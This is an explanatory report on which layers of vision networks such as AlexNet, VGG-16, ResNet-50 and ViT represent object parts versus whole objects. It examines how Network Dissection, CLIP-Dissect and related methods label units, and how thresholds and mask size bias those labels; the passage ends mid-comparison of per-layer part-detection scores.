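# At what depth vision networks represent object parts and whole objects, and how the choice of layer shapes concept explanations

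## What are parts, whole objects and layers in a vision network?

A vision network is an artificial neural network that takes an image as input and computes an output, such as the label "car". It does this through many multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, come from training on example images. The computation runs in steps called layers, and a layer's depth is its position counted from the input. Most research on what happens between input and output concerns two designs, convolutional networks and vision transformers. Both produce intermediate results at every layer, and explaining how a network arrived at "car" requires examining some of them. A car is a whole object made of parts such as wheels, doors and headlights, so it matters which of these each layer represents.

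### From pixels to activation maps

Suppose a convolutional network is given a photograph of a car in a street, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels. The network slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the photograph. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. With suitable weights, the sums are large along vertical edges, for example, and small on the smooth paint of a door. Each filter produces a grid of sums, which becomes an activation map once the network sets the negative sums to zero. The next layer applies its own filters to the stack of maps from the layer before, so it responds to combinations of earlier patterns.

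The maps get coarser deeper in the network. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks. The 50-layer version starts with one layer, followed by four groups of layers. The table gives the size of the maps after the first layer and after each group, and what that size means for a car 160 pixels wide with wheels 32 pixels wide.

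| Point in ResNet-50 | Size of each map | Number of maps | Grid positions across a wheel | Grid positions across the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 112 × 112 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| End of group 1 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 8 | 40 |
| End of group 2 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 4 | 20 |
| End of group 3 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 2 | 10 |
| End of group 4 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 1 | 5 |

By the end, a wheel takes up about one position in the grid, but each of the 2,048 maps can hold different information about that position. The network then averages each map into a single number and computes scores for 1,000 categories from those averages.

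Each value in the last grid depends on a neighbourhood of values in the previous layer, and each of those depends on a neighbourhood in the layer before that. A value in the last grid therefore depends on much more of the image than the patch directly beneath it. The region of the image that can influence a value is its receptive field, which widens with depth in a convolutional network.

Vision transformers, as described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), instead cut the image into squares, typically 16 pixels on a side. An image of height H and width W gives HW/P² squares of side P, so the car photograph gives 196, arranged 14 by 14. The network turns the pixel values of each square into a vector, called a patch token, and adds a code for the square's position. It also includes one extra token and reads the label from that token's final state.

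Each layer then has two steps. In the attention step, every token takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, with weights that depend on how well their contents match. In the second step, a small network processes each token separately. After each step, the layer adds the result to the token instead of overwriting it. The vectors stay the same length in every layer. In the 12-layer version called ViT-Base, each vector has 768 numbers.

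So the grid of tokens does not shrink. The square that shows the front wheel has a token after layer 1 and still has one after layer 12, although by then that token can also hold information about the rest of the car and the street. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. The measurements in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) show that even the lowest layers have some heads that draw on nearby patches and others that draw on distant ones. Going deeper in a transformer therefore need not produce the coarser maps and wider receptive fields that it does in a convolutional network.

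### Units, concepts and explanations

A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a transformer layer. The last group of ResNet-50 ends with 2,048 units, and each produces a 7 by 7 activation map for the car photograph. Suppose one of these maps is high at the two positions over the wheels and close to zero elsewhere, and the same unit behaves this way on other photographs with wheels. It would be natural to label the unit "wheel". In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) made this kind of labelling measurable by comparing the regions where a unit responds strongly with regions that people have outlined and named.

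A concept is a property that a person can describe, such as a texture, a part or an object, matched to something inside the network. A part concept, such as "wheel", covers a component of an object, and a whole-object concept covers all of it. The field uses the term more loosely. *Concept Retrieval* (2025) points out that psychologists use "concept" to mean an abstract mental grouping based on shared meaning, function or context, whereas some work in computer vision counts the wheel of a vehicle as a concept in its own right.

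A concept-based explanation accounts for a network's output in terms of concepts found in one or more of its layers. *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), divides the methods into those that look for a concept in a single unit and those that look for it in a whole layer. The best-known method of the second kind splits the network at a chosen layer. The researcher runs photographs with and without wheels through the lower half, then trains a simple linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the "concept activation vector" for wheels. The researcher then shifts the activations of a car photograph slightly along that direction and checks whether the upper half gives "car" a higher score. If this happens for most car photographs, wheels count in favour of "car" at that layer.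 The researcher has to repeat the procedure to test another layer.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) gives a more recent, stricter definition of an explanation. It also divides the network into a lower and an upper part, and defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of concepts that guarantees the prediction if left unchanged. The set is minimal if removing any concept from it would lose that guarantee. For example, "wheel" and "headlight" together would explain "car" if holding both fixed guaranteed that prediction but holding either one alone fixed did not. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose change is enough to change the prediction.

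Both definitions start from a given list of concepts. If the list includes "car" but no car parts, no explanation of this photograph can mention a wheel. Granularity is how finely an explanation divides an object into parts, and the list partly determines it before anyone runs the network.

### Part and whole are relative terms

Much of the evidence about parts and objects relies on ADE20K, a collection of about 25,000 photographs of scenes with hand-drawn outlines. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) defines a discrete object as something with a well-defined shape, like a car or a person, and "stuff" as shapeless background, like grass or sky. A part is a component of a particular object and has some functional meaning, like a head or a leg. Parts can have parts of their own. For example, a rim belongs to a wheel, and the wheel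 belongs to a car. The car belongs to a street scene. Of the 3,169 labels in the collection, 2,693 name objects or stuff and 476 name parts.

A wheel counts as a part only when we choose to talk about cars. Hinton (2021), in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, makes this explicit with numbered levels, in which a whole relative to the level below is a part relative to the level above. The right level also depends on the task. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, give the example of a stack of chairs. Someone carrying the stack to another room does best to treat it as one object, someone counting chairs needs the individual chairs, and someone repairing a chair may need its legs and seat.

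Label sets differ in what they count as a part or a whole object. ADE20K-Part-234, which *OV-PARTS* (2023) uses to test how well models outline parts, divides a car into bumper, door, headlight, hood, license plate, logo, mirror, wheel, window and wiper, but not rim. It also lists "door" as a whole object, with a frame, a handle, a knob and a panel as its parts. PACO-LVIS gives a car a rim, a grille and a roof but no door, according to the lists in *CALICO* (2024). A unit that responded only to car doors would therefore get an accurate name from ADE20K-Part-234 but not from PACO-LVIS. Bau and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method, since a unit that matches a concept missing from the labels will score badly however clear its behaviour is.

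Even with fixed rules, people label images unevenly, so the labels that serve as ground truth are quite noisy. A single expert annotated all of ADE20K, and Zhou and colleagues had the same person redo 61 images six months later. On average, 82.4% of the pixels got the same label as before. Different names for the same thing, such as "car" one time and "truck" the next, accounted for 6.0% of pixels. Two outside annotators, working on 20 images, disagreed with the expert on 58.5% and 75% of pixels. For the one who disagreed less, most of the disagreement came from objects that the annotator had not labelled.

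Units are also hard to sort into "part" and "whole" because the two overlap. A pixel on the tyre in the car photograph belongs to both the wheel and the car, and it is also black. Bau and colleagues therefore let one pixel carry several labels at once. A unit that responds to the car's wheels necessarily responds to a piece of the car. Whether to call it a wheel unit or a car unit depends on how much of the rest of the car it responds to and on the cutoff one chooses.

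### Two hierarchies that are easy to confuse

Greff and colleagues caution that the part-whole hierarchy differs from the feature hierarchy typical of neural networks. A network's layers therefore don't necessarily match the levels of an object, with rims near the bottom, wheels above them and cars at the top.

The feature hierarchy arises because each layer builds on earlier ones. Early filters respond to edges, later ones to combinations of edges, and still later ones to something like a dark ring with spokes. Training fixes this wiring, which is the same for every photograph. The part-whole hierarchy relates particular things in one photograph. For example, one wheel belongs to a car, and the wheel behind it belongs to a van parked further along. Greff and colleagues treat parts as objects themselves, which a system has to separate out anew for each scene. In their account, the relation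 "is part of" is general enough to apply to a wheel and a car as well as to a window and a house.

Suppose a photograph shows a car and a van, and a network's wheel, car and van units all respond strongly. Those responses show that wheels, a car and a van are present, but not which wheels belong to which vehicle. Greff and colleagues illustrate the problem with fruit. A network that represents only the features red, green, apple and pear cannot distinguish a red apple beside a green pear from a green apple beside a red pear. The positions of responses in the activation maps help, because features at the same spot probably belong together. They help most when objects are well separated and of a size that fits the receptive field, and less when the van is half hidden behind the car.

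The connections between layers do not show which parts belong to a specific object either. A deep car unit may well take input from a shallower wheel unit, but *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (2021) describes such connections as potential ones, only some of which apply to any specific object. Hinton points out that every photograph has its own tree of parts and wholes, and that a network with fixed wiring cannot set aside a new group of neurons for each node.

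Hinton's proposed solution, a design called GLOM, gives every location in the image several vectors, one for each level. A spot on the rim would have a vector for the rim, one for the wheel, one for the car and one for the street, and all the spots on the car would share the same car vector. GLOM was only an idea, as Hinton says at the outset. It is still a useful comparison because it shows what an explicit part-whole representation would involve, and neither ResNet-50 nor ViT-Base has a component designed to hold one.

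Training might still teach a network to bind features into objects. Greff and colleagues wrote in 2020 that existing networks could not do this flexibly, but Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, found evidence against the strong form of that claim. They took pairs of patch tokens from DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained without human labels, and trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict whether both patches came from the same object. It was right 90.2% of the time, against 72.6% for always answering "different". For MAE, a transformer that learns by filling in missing patches, the best accuracy was only 76.3%, so the ability seems to depend on how the network was trained. Li and colleagues treat each token as the sum of two components, one for what the patch looks like and one for which other patches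 it belongs with. They assume this split rather than derive it, but it is close to the distinction Greff and colleagues wanted.

A probe can pick up a correlation in the activations that the network doesn't use, as Lee and colleagues note. Li and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing the same-object signal from the activations. The network's performance got worse, which suggests that it uses the signal.

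Knowing that two patches belong to the same object is weaker than knowing that one is part of the other. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, repeated the probing on DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 with ADE20K's part labels. The probe linked a patch on a part to a patch on its whole as often as it linked two patches within the whole. For the car photograph, this would mean that the signal groups the wheel with the car but doesn't mark the wheel as a distinct object. The link also weakens with distance. The probe correctly joined 97.5% of pairs on objects that cover 2 to 4 patches, but only 61.6% on objects of 64 patches or more, a size that a car in the foreground easily reaches. It also had more trouble separating two objects of the same class, so a second car would be harder to tell apart from the first than the van would be. The exact numbers deserve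 some caution because they come from one independent researcher who probed only a few layers.

Therefore, if wheel units appeared at a shallower layer than car units, that would be a fact about the feature hierarchy, but it would not show that the network represents this car as made of these wheels. The definitions leave two questions about the photograph open. The first is at what depth each kind of concept, the wheel or the car, can be found. The second is how much the choice of layer determines whether an explanation of the answer "car" that uses concepts from a single layer shows one car or a collection of wheels, doors and headlights.

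## How does Network Dissection decide that a unit detects a part or an object?

To find the depth at which a network represents wheels or cars, researchers need a rule for when a unit counts as a wheel or car detector. The best-known rule comes from Bau and colleagues' Network Dissection, which judges each unit by how well it outlines some concept in photographs.

### The labelled images

Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets, including ADE20K, into Broden (the "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset"), which has labels in six categories.

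| Category | Labels | Average images per label |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, and the other labels apply to individual pixels. A program assigns one of the eleven colour names to every pixel. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms and dropped words for position, so the left front leg of a cat is labelled both "cat" and "leg". A part label like "wheel" therefore covers the wheels of different vehicles.

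There are about two and a half times as many object labels as part labels, so a unit has more chances to match an object than a part.

### From responses to a label

For each unit, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run all the Broden images through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit's response exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, counted over all the images. Every unit has its own threshold.
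3. Enlarge each map to the resolution of the labels, filling in the values between grid positions by interpolation. The pixels at or above the threshold form the unit's mask.
4. Compare the mask with every concept in Broden by computing the intersection over union (IoU). For unit k and concept c, this is IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|, where M is the unit's mask in an image and L is the region labelled c. The sums run over all images that have at least one label in the same category as c.
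5. Count the unit as a detector for c if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep only the one with the highest score.

To compare layers or networks, Bau and colleagues count the distinct labels that the units receive, which they call unique detectors, so ten units labeled "wheel" count as one.

An IoU of 0.04 is a small overlap. If a mask and a concept each cover 5,000 pixels, they reach it by sharing about 385, so 92% of the mask can lie outside the concept. This is still far above chance, since in a set of a million pixels a randomly placed mask of that size would share about 25. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off as low and unexplained. It also points out that few units pass even in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, and that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit. Bau and colleagues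 report that other cut-offs leave the ranking of networks unchanged, but the balance between part and object labels could still change.

### One mask, two labels

Suppose a miniature Broden has 1,000,000 pixels, and all of its images have both object and part labels. Cars cover 20,000 pixels. Wheels cover 3,000, all of them on cars. A unit's mask has 5,000 pixels, or 0.5% of the total, of which 4,500 fall on cars and 500 on the road. Of the 4,500 on cars, 2,000 are on wheels. (All these numbers are invented.)

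| Label | Labelled pixels | Shared with the mask | Covered by either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 20,000 | 4,500 | 20,500 | 0.22 |
| Wheel | 3,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 0.33 |

Both scores are above 0.04, and the unit keeps the label "wheel" even though 90% of its mask lies on cars and only 40% on wheels. "Car" scores lower because the mask misses 15,500 car pixels, most of which a 5,000-pixel mask could not have covered.

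A looser threshold would let the mask cover more of the image, say 2% of the pixels, or 20,000. If 16,000 of these fall on cars, including all 3,000 wheel pixels, "car" now scores 16,000/24,000, or 0.67, and "wheel" scores 3,000/20,000, or 0.15. Network Dissection would now classify the unit as a whole-object detector instead of a part detector, although the network hasn't changed. The unit responds to cars in general and most strongly around the wheels, and the threshold determines which of these the label reflects.

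### How the size of the mask can favour one level

There is a general limit behind this example. It follows from the formula by simple arithmetic and is not a result that Bau and colleagues report. Say the mask covers a share m of the pixels and the concept a share c. The area they have in common is at most the smaller of the two, and the area that either covers is at least the larger, so

IoU ≤ min(m, c) / max(m, c).

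With m fixed at 0.5%, a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels can reach a score of 1. The maximum score falls to 0.25 for a concept that covers 2%, like the cars above, and to 0.1 for one that covers 5%. If a concept covers 12.5% or more, no unit can count as a detector for it, even if the unit's whole mask lies on the concept. No unit can count as a detector for a very rare or tiny concept that covers 0.02% of the pixels or less, either.

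The shares are measured over the whole image set, so a label's frequency matters as much as its size. A scene label covers entire images, but if it applies to one image in 200, its share is 0.5%, the same as the mask's. The limit therefore penalises common, large objects rather than whole objects in general. It also tends to favour a part over the object that contains it, because the object covers more area. Pooled labels can be exceptions, such as "head", which includes the heads of many kinds of animal and could cover more pixels than "cat".

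The rule about categories in step 4 can shift the limit. For "wheel", only the mask pixels in images with part labels count, and all the labelled wheels are in those images. If half of the mask falls in other images, the mask is effectively halved. This doubles the limit for a part smaller than the remaining mask and halves it for a part larger than the original mask. The excluded pixels also can't count against the label. A unit could respond to mailboxes in images without part labels without lowering its "wheel" score, but its "car" score would drop if those images had object labels.

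Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tried thresholds that keep between 0.25% and 4% of responses in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the original paper. With looser thresholds, more units got labels for colours, textures and large regions. One unit detected paintings and another detected horses at the usual threshold, but "brown" became the best match for both at a loose one. The limit above helps explain this. Eleven colours together cover all the pixels, so an average colour covers about 9%. Its highest possible IoU is 0.055 with a 0.5% mask and 0.44 with a 4% mask.

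La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, found the same shift towards colours but doubt that area explains it. They argue that colours and objects have similar average areas, yet loosening the threshold helps colours and hurts objects. This argument seems weak if the averages are per image, because a typical colour label occurs in over a hundred times as many images as a typical object label. Their stronger evidence is that a unit's highest responses get a different mix of labels from its lowest ones, even when the two ranges are equally wide. This suggests that the strength of the response matters as well as the size of the mask.

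The enlargement in step 3 creates a bias against parts. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (2021) notes that an IoU computed over a set of images penalises errors on small objects more than on large ones, and that it works less well when activation maps are coarse. Suppose the enlarged mask extends 8 pixels beyond the true outline on every side. The IoU in a single image would then drop to 0.44 for a wheel of 32 by 32 pixels, but only to 0.76 for a car of 160 by 80 pixels. In a network like ResNet-50, whose maps get coarser with depth, this would make small parts harder to detect in deep layers, whatever those layers represent. Parts could then appear to be represented at shallower depths than they are.

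### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues checked the labels with human raters on AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), which they had trained to recognise places. For each unit, raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted and judged whether a given phrase described most of the patches. The phrase was either Network Dissection's label or a description that people had written in an earlier study. The check covered only "interpretable" units, those for which raters had accepted the human description.

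| Layer | Interpretable units | Human description accepted | Network Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The labels are much less reliable near the input. Bau and colleagues attribute this to Broden's vocabulary, whose colours and textures describe only a minority of conv1 units well. A comparison between layers therefore partly measures how well the vocabulary suits each layer.

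In the breakdown by Zhou and colleagues, raters accepted 75% of part labels and the same share of object labels at conv5, but at conv3 they accepted 85% of part labels and only 57% of object labels. If these rates are representative, counts of object detectors in the middle of the network are too high, and correcting them would place object detectors deeper relative to part detectors. However, the part figures come from only 13 units at conv3 and 16 at conv5.

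This check also can't catch labels that are too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that rating only the most strongly activating images measures recall, by which they mean the share of the unit's strong responses that fit the label. In their example, a unit that responds to all pets and nothing else is tested on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Both "pet" and "animal" have a recall of 1. Similarly, raters could well accept "car" for a unit that responds only to wheels, since every highlighted patch shows a car.

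IoU does better here, with a score of 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures, and IoU was one of only five that passed both their checks for labels that are too narrow or too broad. But the unit in this example is active on every pet. IoU may still prefer a label that is too narrow when the mask can cover only a small piece of a common object, as with the cars above.

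### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to label single units. Earlier research had suggested that random mixtures of deep units are as meaningful as the units themselves. If so, labelling a unit would reveal nothing special about it.

Network Dissection replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's conv5 with 256 random mixtures, each a weighted sum of all the original units. This rotates the layer's activation vectors without losing information, because the next layer can reverse the rotation before doing its usual computation. Even so, the number of unique detectors fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

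Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a network can work with the rotated version by freezing the lower layers and retraining the upper ones. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

The result gives some reason to trust the conv5 labels. If almost any response pattern could match one of Broden's many concepts, the random mixtures would have matched about as many concepts as the real units did.

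It also makes comparisons between layers harder to interpret. The rotated layer contains the same information about wheels and cars as the original, but has a fifth as many unique detectors. A low count can therefore mean that a layer lacks a concept or that it spreads the concept over many units. Training choices also seem to affect the number of detectors. Adding batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but clearly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation allows the layers to rotate during training.

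If some layers spread concepts across more units than others, the number of part detectors could rise or fall with depth without any change in the concepts the layers represent. The rotation test covered only conv5, so it can't show whether this happens. *Net2Vec* (2018), a related method, partly avoids the problem by learning to outline each concept from all the units in a layer, as well as from the best single unit. Neither the rotation test nor the human ratings show that the network uses a wheel unit to recognise cars, a limitation that *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* also raises.

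### Combining labels and looking at weaker responses

One fix is to let a label combine several concepts. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, search for formulas that join Broden concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Checking every formula would take too long, so at each step they keep the ten best and extend only those. On the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer ResNet, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. A unit that Network Dissection labels "bullring" responds to most kinds of sports field, and using a formula raised its IoU from 0.05 to 0.17.

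Formulas can also mix parts and wholes. In the car example, suppose windows cover 6,000 car pixels, doors cover 4,000, and the mask overlaps neither. "Car AND NOT window AND NOT door" then covers 10,000 pixels and scores 4,500/10,500, or 0.43. This is higher than the 0.33 for "wheel", and the formula describes the unit better. "Car OR wheel" would score the same as "car", since all the wheels are on cars.

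Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. A single label is therefore misleading for many units. Some formulas only approximate a concept that Broden lacks. For example, the best short formula for a unit that responds to vertical rails was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

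La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially, so higher scores need careful interpretation. The search can also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) offers a search that always finds it.

Mu and Andreas still use only the top 0.5% of responses, but La Rosa and colleagues sort each unit's nonzero responses into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and find a formula for each. On the last layer of an 18-layer ResNet, the formulas for the weakest range were mostly unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey". Untrained networks produced the same kind of label in every range, so the method returns such labels when a unit has learned nothing in particular. Yet the weakest range had the highest average IoU, 0.27, against 0.09 for the strongest. A high score can evidently come from a large mask overlapping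 with large areas of colour, so scores are not comparable across masks of different sizes.

Stronger responses tended to match more specific objects, while weaker ones often covered the surroundings of the same object. Both affect the network's predictions. Blocking any one of the four stronger ranges changed 11.6% to 13.8% of them, and blocking only the top 0.5% of responses changed 12.9%. Network Dissection's label therefore leaves out responses that matter to the output. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a unit's activation as a weighted sum of concepts, so it doesn't need to divide the responses into ranges.

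### Labelling with CLIP

All the methods that score a mask need images with outlined concepts, which are expensive to produce. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, replace the outlines with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns both into vectors and gives a picture of a wheel a vector close to that of the word "wheel". CLIP-Dissect needs only a set of unlabelled images and a list of words, and it has three steps:

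1. Compute how well every image matches every word. For image i and word j, the match is the inner product of their two CLIP vectors.
2. Run the same images through the network under study. Average the unit's activation map over all positions, so that each image gives one number.
3. Compare the unit's list of numbers with each word's list of matches, and label the unit with the most similar word.

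The similarity measure matters a lot. Cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two lists of numbers, does poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng get their best results with a measure of the form log p(word | the unit's top images) − λ log p(word). The first term raises the score of words that fit the images with the strongest responses, and the second lowers the score of words that fit almost any image, with λ setting the size of the penalty. Each image is weighted by its probability of belonging to the unit's top images, so there is no sharp cut-off.

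Oikarinen and Weng compared Network Dissection with CLIP-Dissect on the output units of a network that classifies places, where the correct label for each unit is the name of its class. They used the 267 units whose class names appear in Broden and gave both methods the same images and list of concepts. CLIP-Dissect named 58.05% of the units exactly right, and Network Dissection named 43.82%. These units all represent whole scenes, so the comparison doesn't show how well either method separates parts from objects.

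For that purpose, CLIP-Dissect has a weakness that Network Dissection lacks, because it averages over positions and so discards where the unit responded. Most photographs that show a car's wheels also show the rest of the car, so a wheel unit and a car unit could produce nearly the same list of numbers. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that their labels are sometimes too high-level for the unit, which here would mean labeling a wheel unit "car". CLIP-Dissect can use any list of words, including one that names both parts and wholes, but a longer list doesn't restore the missing positions.

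## At which layers of convolutional networks do textures, parts and objects appear?

Studies that count detectors by layer give weak support to the claim that part detectors are most common at a shallower layer than object detectors, and almost none to the claim that parts first appear at a shallower layer than objects. People often summarise what the layers of a convolutional network respond to as "textures, then parts, then objects", which could mean either claim.

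Most of this evidence comes from AlexNet, whose last convolutional layer is conv5, and from the deeper VGG-16. VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers in five groups. Its conv5_1 is the first layer of the fifth group, and conv5_3 is its last convolutional layer.

### What people saw in two AlexNets

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, compared two AlexNet networks. One had learned to sort 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 object categories, and the other to sort 2.4 million photographs from the Places dataset into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries.

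To label each unit, an online worker looked at the 60 images that activated it most strongly, cut down to the regions responsible. The worker described in their own words what these regions had in common, marked the images that didn't fit, and assigned the description to one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. Zhou and colleagues kept only the units for which more than 75% of the images fitted the description, which left about 60% of the units in each layer.

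In both networks, simple elements and colours were most common near the input, and objects and scenes in the last layers. The scene network had more object and scene units. The object network had more part units, and their share was highest around conv4, the second-to-last convolutional layer. This is the earliest evidence in this report that parts peak before the last layer, but it depends on how workers understood "part" and "object", since a cut-out of a wheel usually shows some of the car too.

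### Counting units layer by layer

Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison using Network Dissection's labels. In both networks, colours and textures dominated at conv1 and conv2. More object and part detectors appeared at conv5, and in these results neither type came before the other.

The longer version of Zhou and colleagues' work gives separate counts for the scene network, which cover the units whose human descriptions raters had accepted.

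| Layer | All units | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| conv2 | 256 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| conv3 | 384 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| conv4 | 384 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| conv5 | 256 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Colour units appear early, and their share falls from 38% of all units at conv1 to 5% at conv5. Texture units remain common for much longer, making up 17% to 21% of units from conv1 to conv4 before dropping to 9% at conv5. At conv4, they still outnumber part units by more than four to one.

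Object units appear before part units, with 22 object units and no part units at conv2. These early object units are less certain than the later ones, because a second group of raters accepted the human description for 68% of them at conv2 and 90% at conv5. Some also probably don't detect objects like cars or dogs. The table uses Broden's categories, which don't include a separate one for surfaces, so background such as sky probably counts as an object. A shallow unit could detect sky by its colour and smoothness. A sky unit at conv2 wouldn't be evidence about whether wheels are detected before cars, because sky has no parts like wheels or doors.

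From conv3 onwards, the numbers of part units and object units follow the same pattern. Both are highest at conv4, but conv5 has a third fewer units in total, and as a share of all units both are highest at conv5 (6% for parts and 45% for objects). There are about eight object units per part unit at conv3 and seven at conv5. If object units replaced part units in deeper layers, this ratio should rise with depth, although with only 13 to 17 part units per layer, I wouldn't read much into a small change in either direction.

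The number of units in a layer affects these counts. When Zhou and colleagues tripled the width of conv5 to 768 units and retrained the network, it classified scenes about as well as before but had many more unique detectors. Widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more. AlexNet's layers range from 96 to 384 units, so a peak in the raw counts may partly reflect that layer's width.

In conv5 of the scene network, part detectors and object detectors both begin to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through the training photographs. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that units in this layer detect textures or materials before they detect parts or objects.

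### A small shift in VGG-16

The clearest case of parts peaking before objects is a deeper network, a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, dissected all thirteen of its convolutional layers. Units matched the most object classes at conv5_3, the last of these layers, and the most parts two layers earlier.

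| Layer | Object classes | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_1 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| conv5_3 | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

Both layers have 512 units and activation maps of the same size, so neither layer width nor the enlargement of coarse maps can explain the difference. Both factors could affect a comparison of AlexNet's layers.

The growth in object classes is large, but the peak in parts amounts to three classes in one trained network, so another training run could plausibly erase it. The decline in parts after the peak may also come from the labelling. If each unit keeps only its best label, as in the original procedure, a part can drop out of the count when a deeper unit matches the whole object better. To use invented numbers, a unit at conv5_1 might have an IoU of 0.10 with wheels and 0.08 with cars, while a similar unit at conv5_3 has 0.10 and 0.12. The label changes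 from "wheel" to "car", although the deeper unit matches wheels just as well.

The number of part classes that units match seems to level off in the last group of layers, while the number of object classes keeps growing. The layers still do not divide cleanly into a stage for parts and a later stage for objects, because units at conv5_1 already match slightly more object classes than part classes, and units at conv5_3 still match 22 part classes.

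Zhou and colleagues also compared layers in AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and the 152-layer ResNet, all trained on scenes. Deeper layers had more object and scene detectors in all four networks, but the researchers didn't extend this claim to parts. All four designs date from 2012 to 2015, so this result is limited evidence about newer convolutional networks.

### How accurately units find particular parts

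In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) measured how well layers represent individual parts, which a count of labels doesn't show. They tested 105 parts of 16 kinds of object, using outlines from the PASCAL-Part dataset. Their main network was an AlexNet trained to classify ImageNet images and then to detect objects.

They cropped each photograph to the object and treated every local peak in a unit's activation map as a guess at where the part was. A guess was correct if its box had an IoU of at least 0.4 with the part's true box. They scored each unit by average precision (AP), which here runs from 0 to 100. AP is high when a unit's strongest peaks fall on most instances of the part and rarely fall elsewhere.

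Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did a lot to improve how well the units detected parts. A receptive field at conv5 covers most of the object, so it is too large to serve as a box around an ear. They therefore trained a linear model for each pairing of a unit and a part, which predicted the box from the peak's position and the nine responses around it. They also searched for the best combination of units for each part, using an algorithm that repeatedly mixes and alters the most successful combinations.

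| Part | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's eye | 0.6 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Cat's ear | 1.9 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 17.5 |
| Cat's head | 16.8 | 21.2 | 30.6 | 44.5 | 53.9 |
| Person's head | 6.6 | 8.7 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 58.2 |
| Bicycle wheel | 14.2 | 41.4 | 49.2 | 60.0 | 57.1 |
| Cow's torso | 43.1 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 63.6 | 65.2 |
| Mean of 105 parts, best single unit | 9.0 | 12.4 | 16.5 | 17.8 | 19.0 |
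| Mean of 105 parts, best combination | 9.6 | 14.4 | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |

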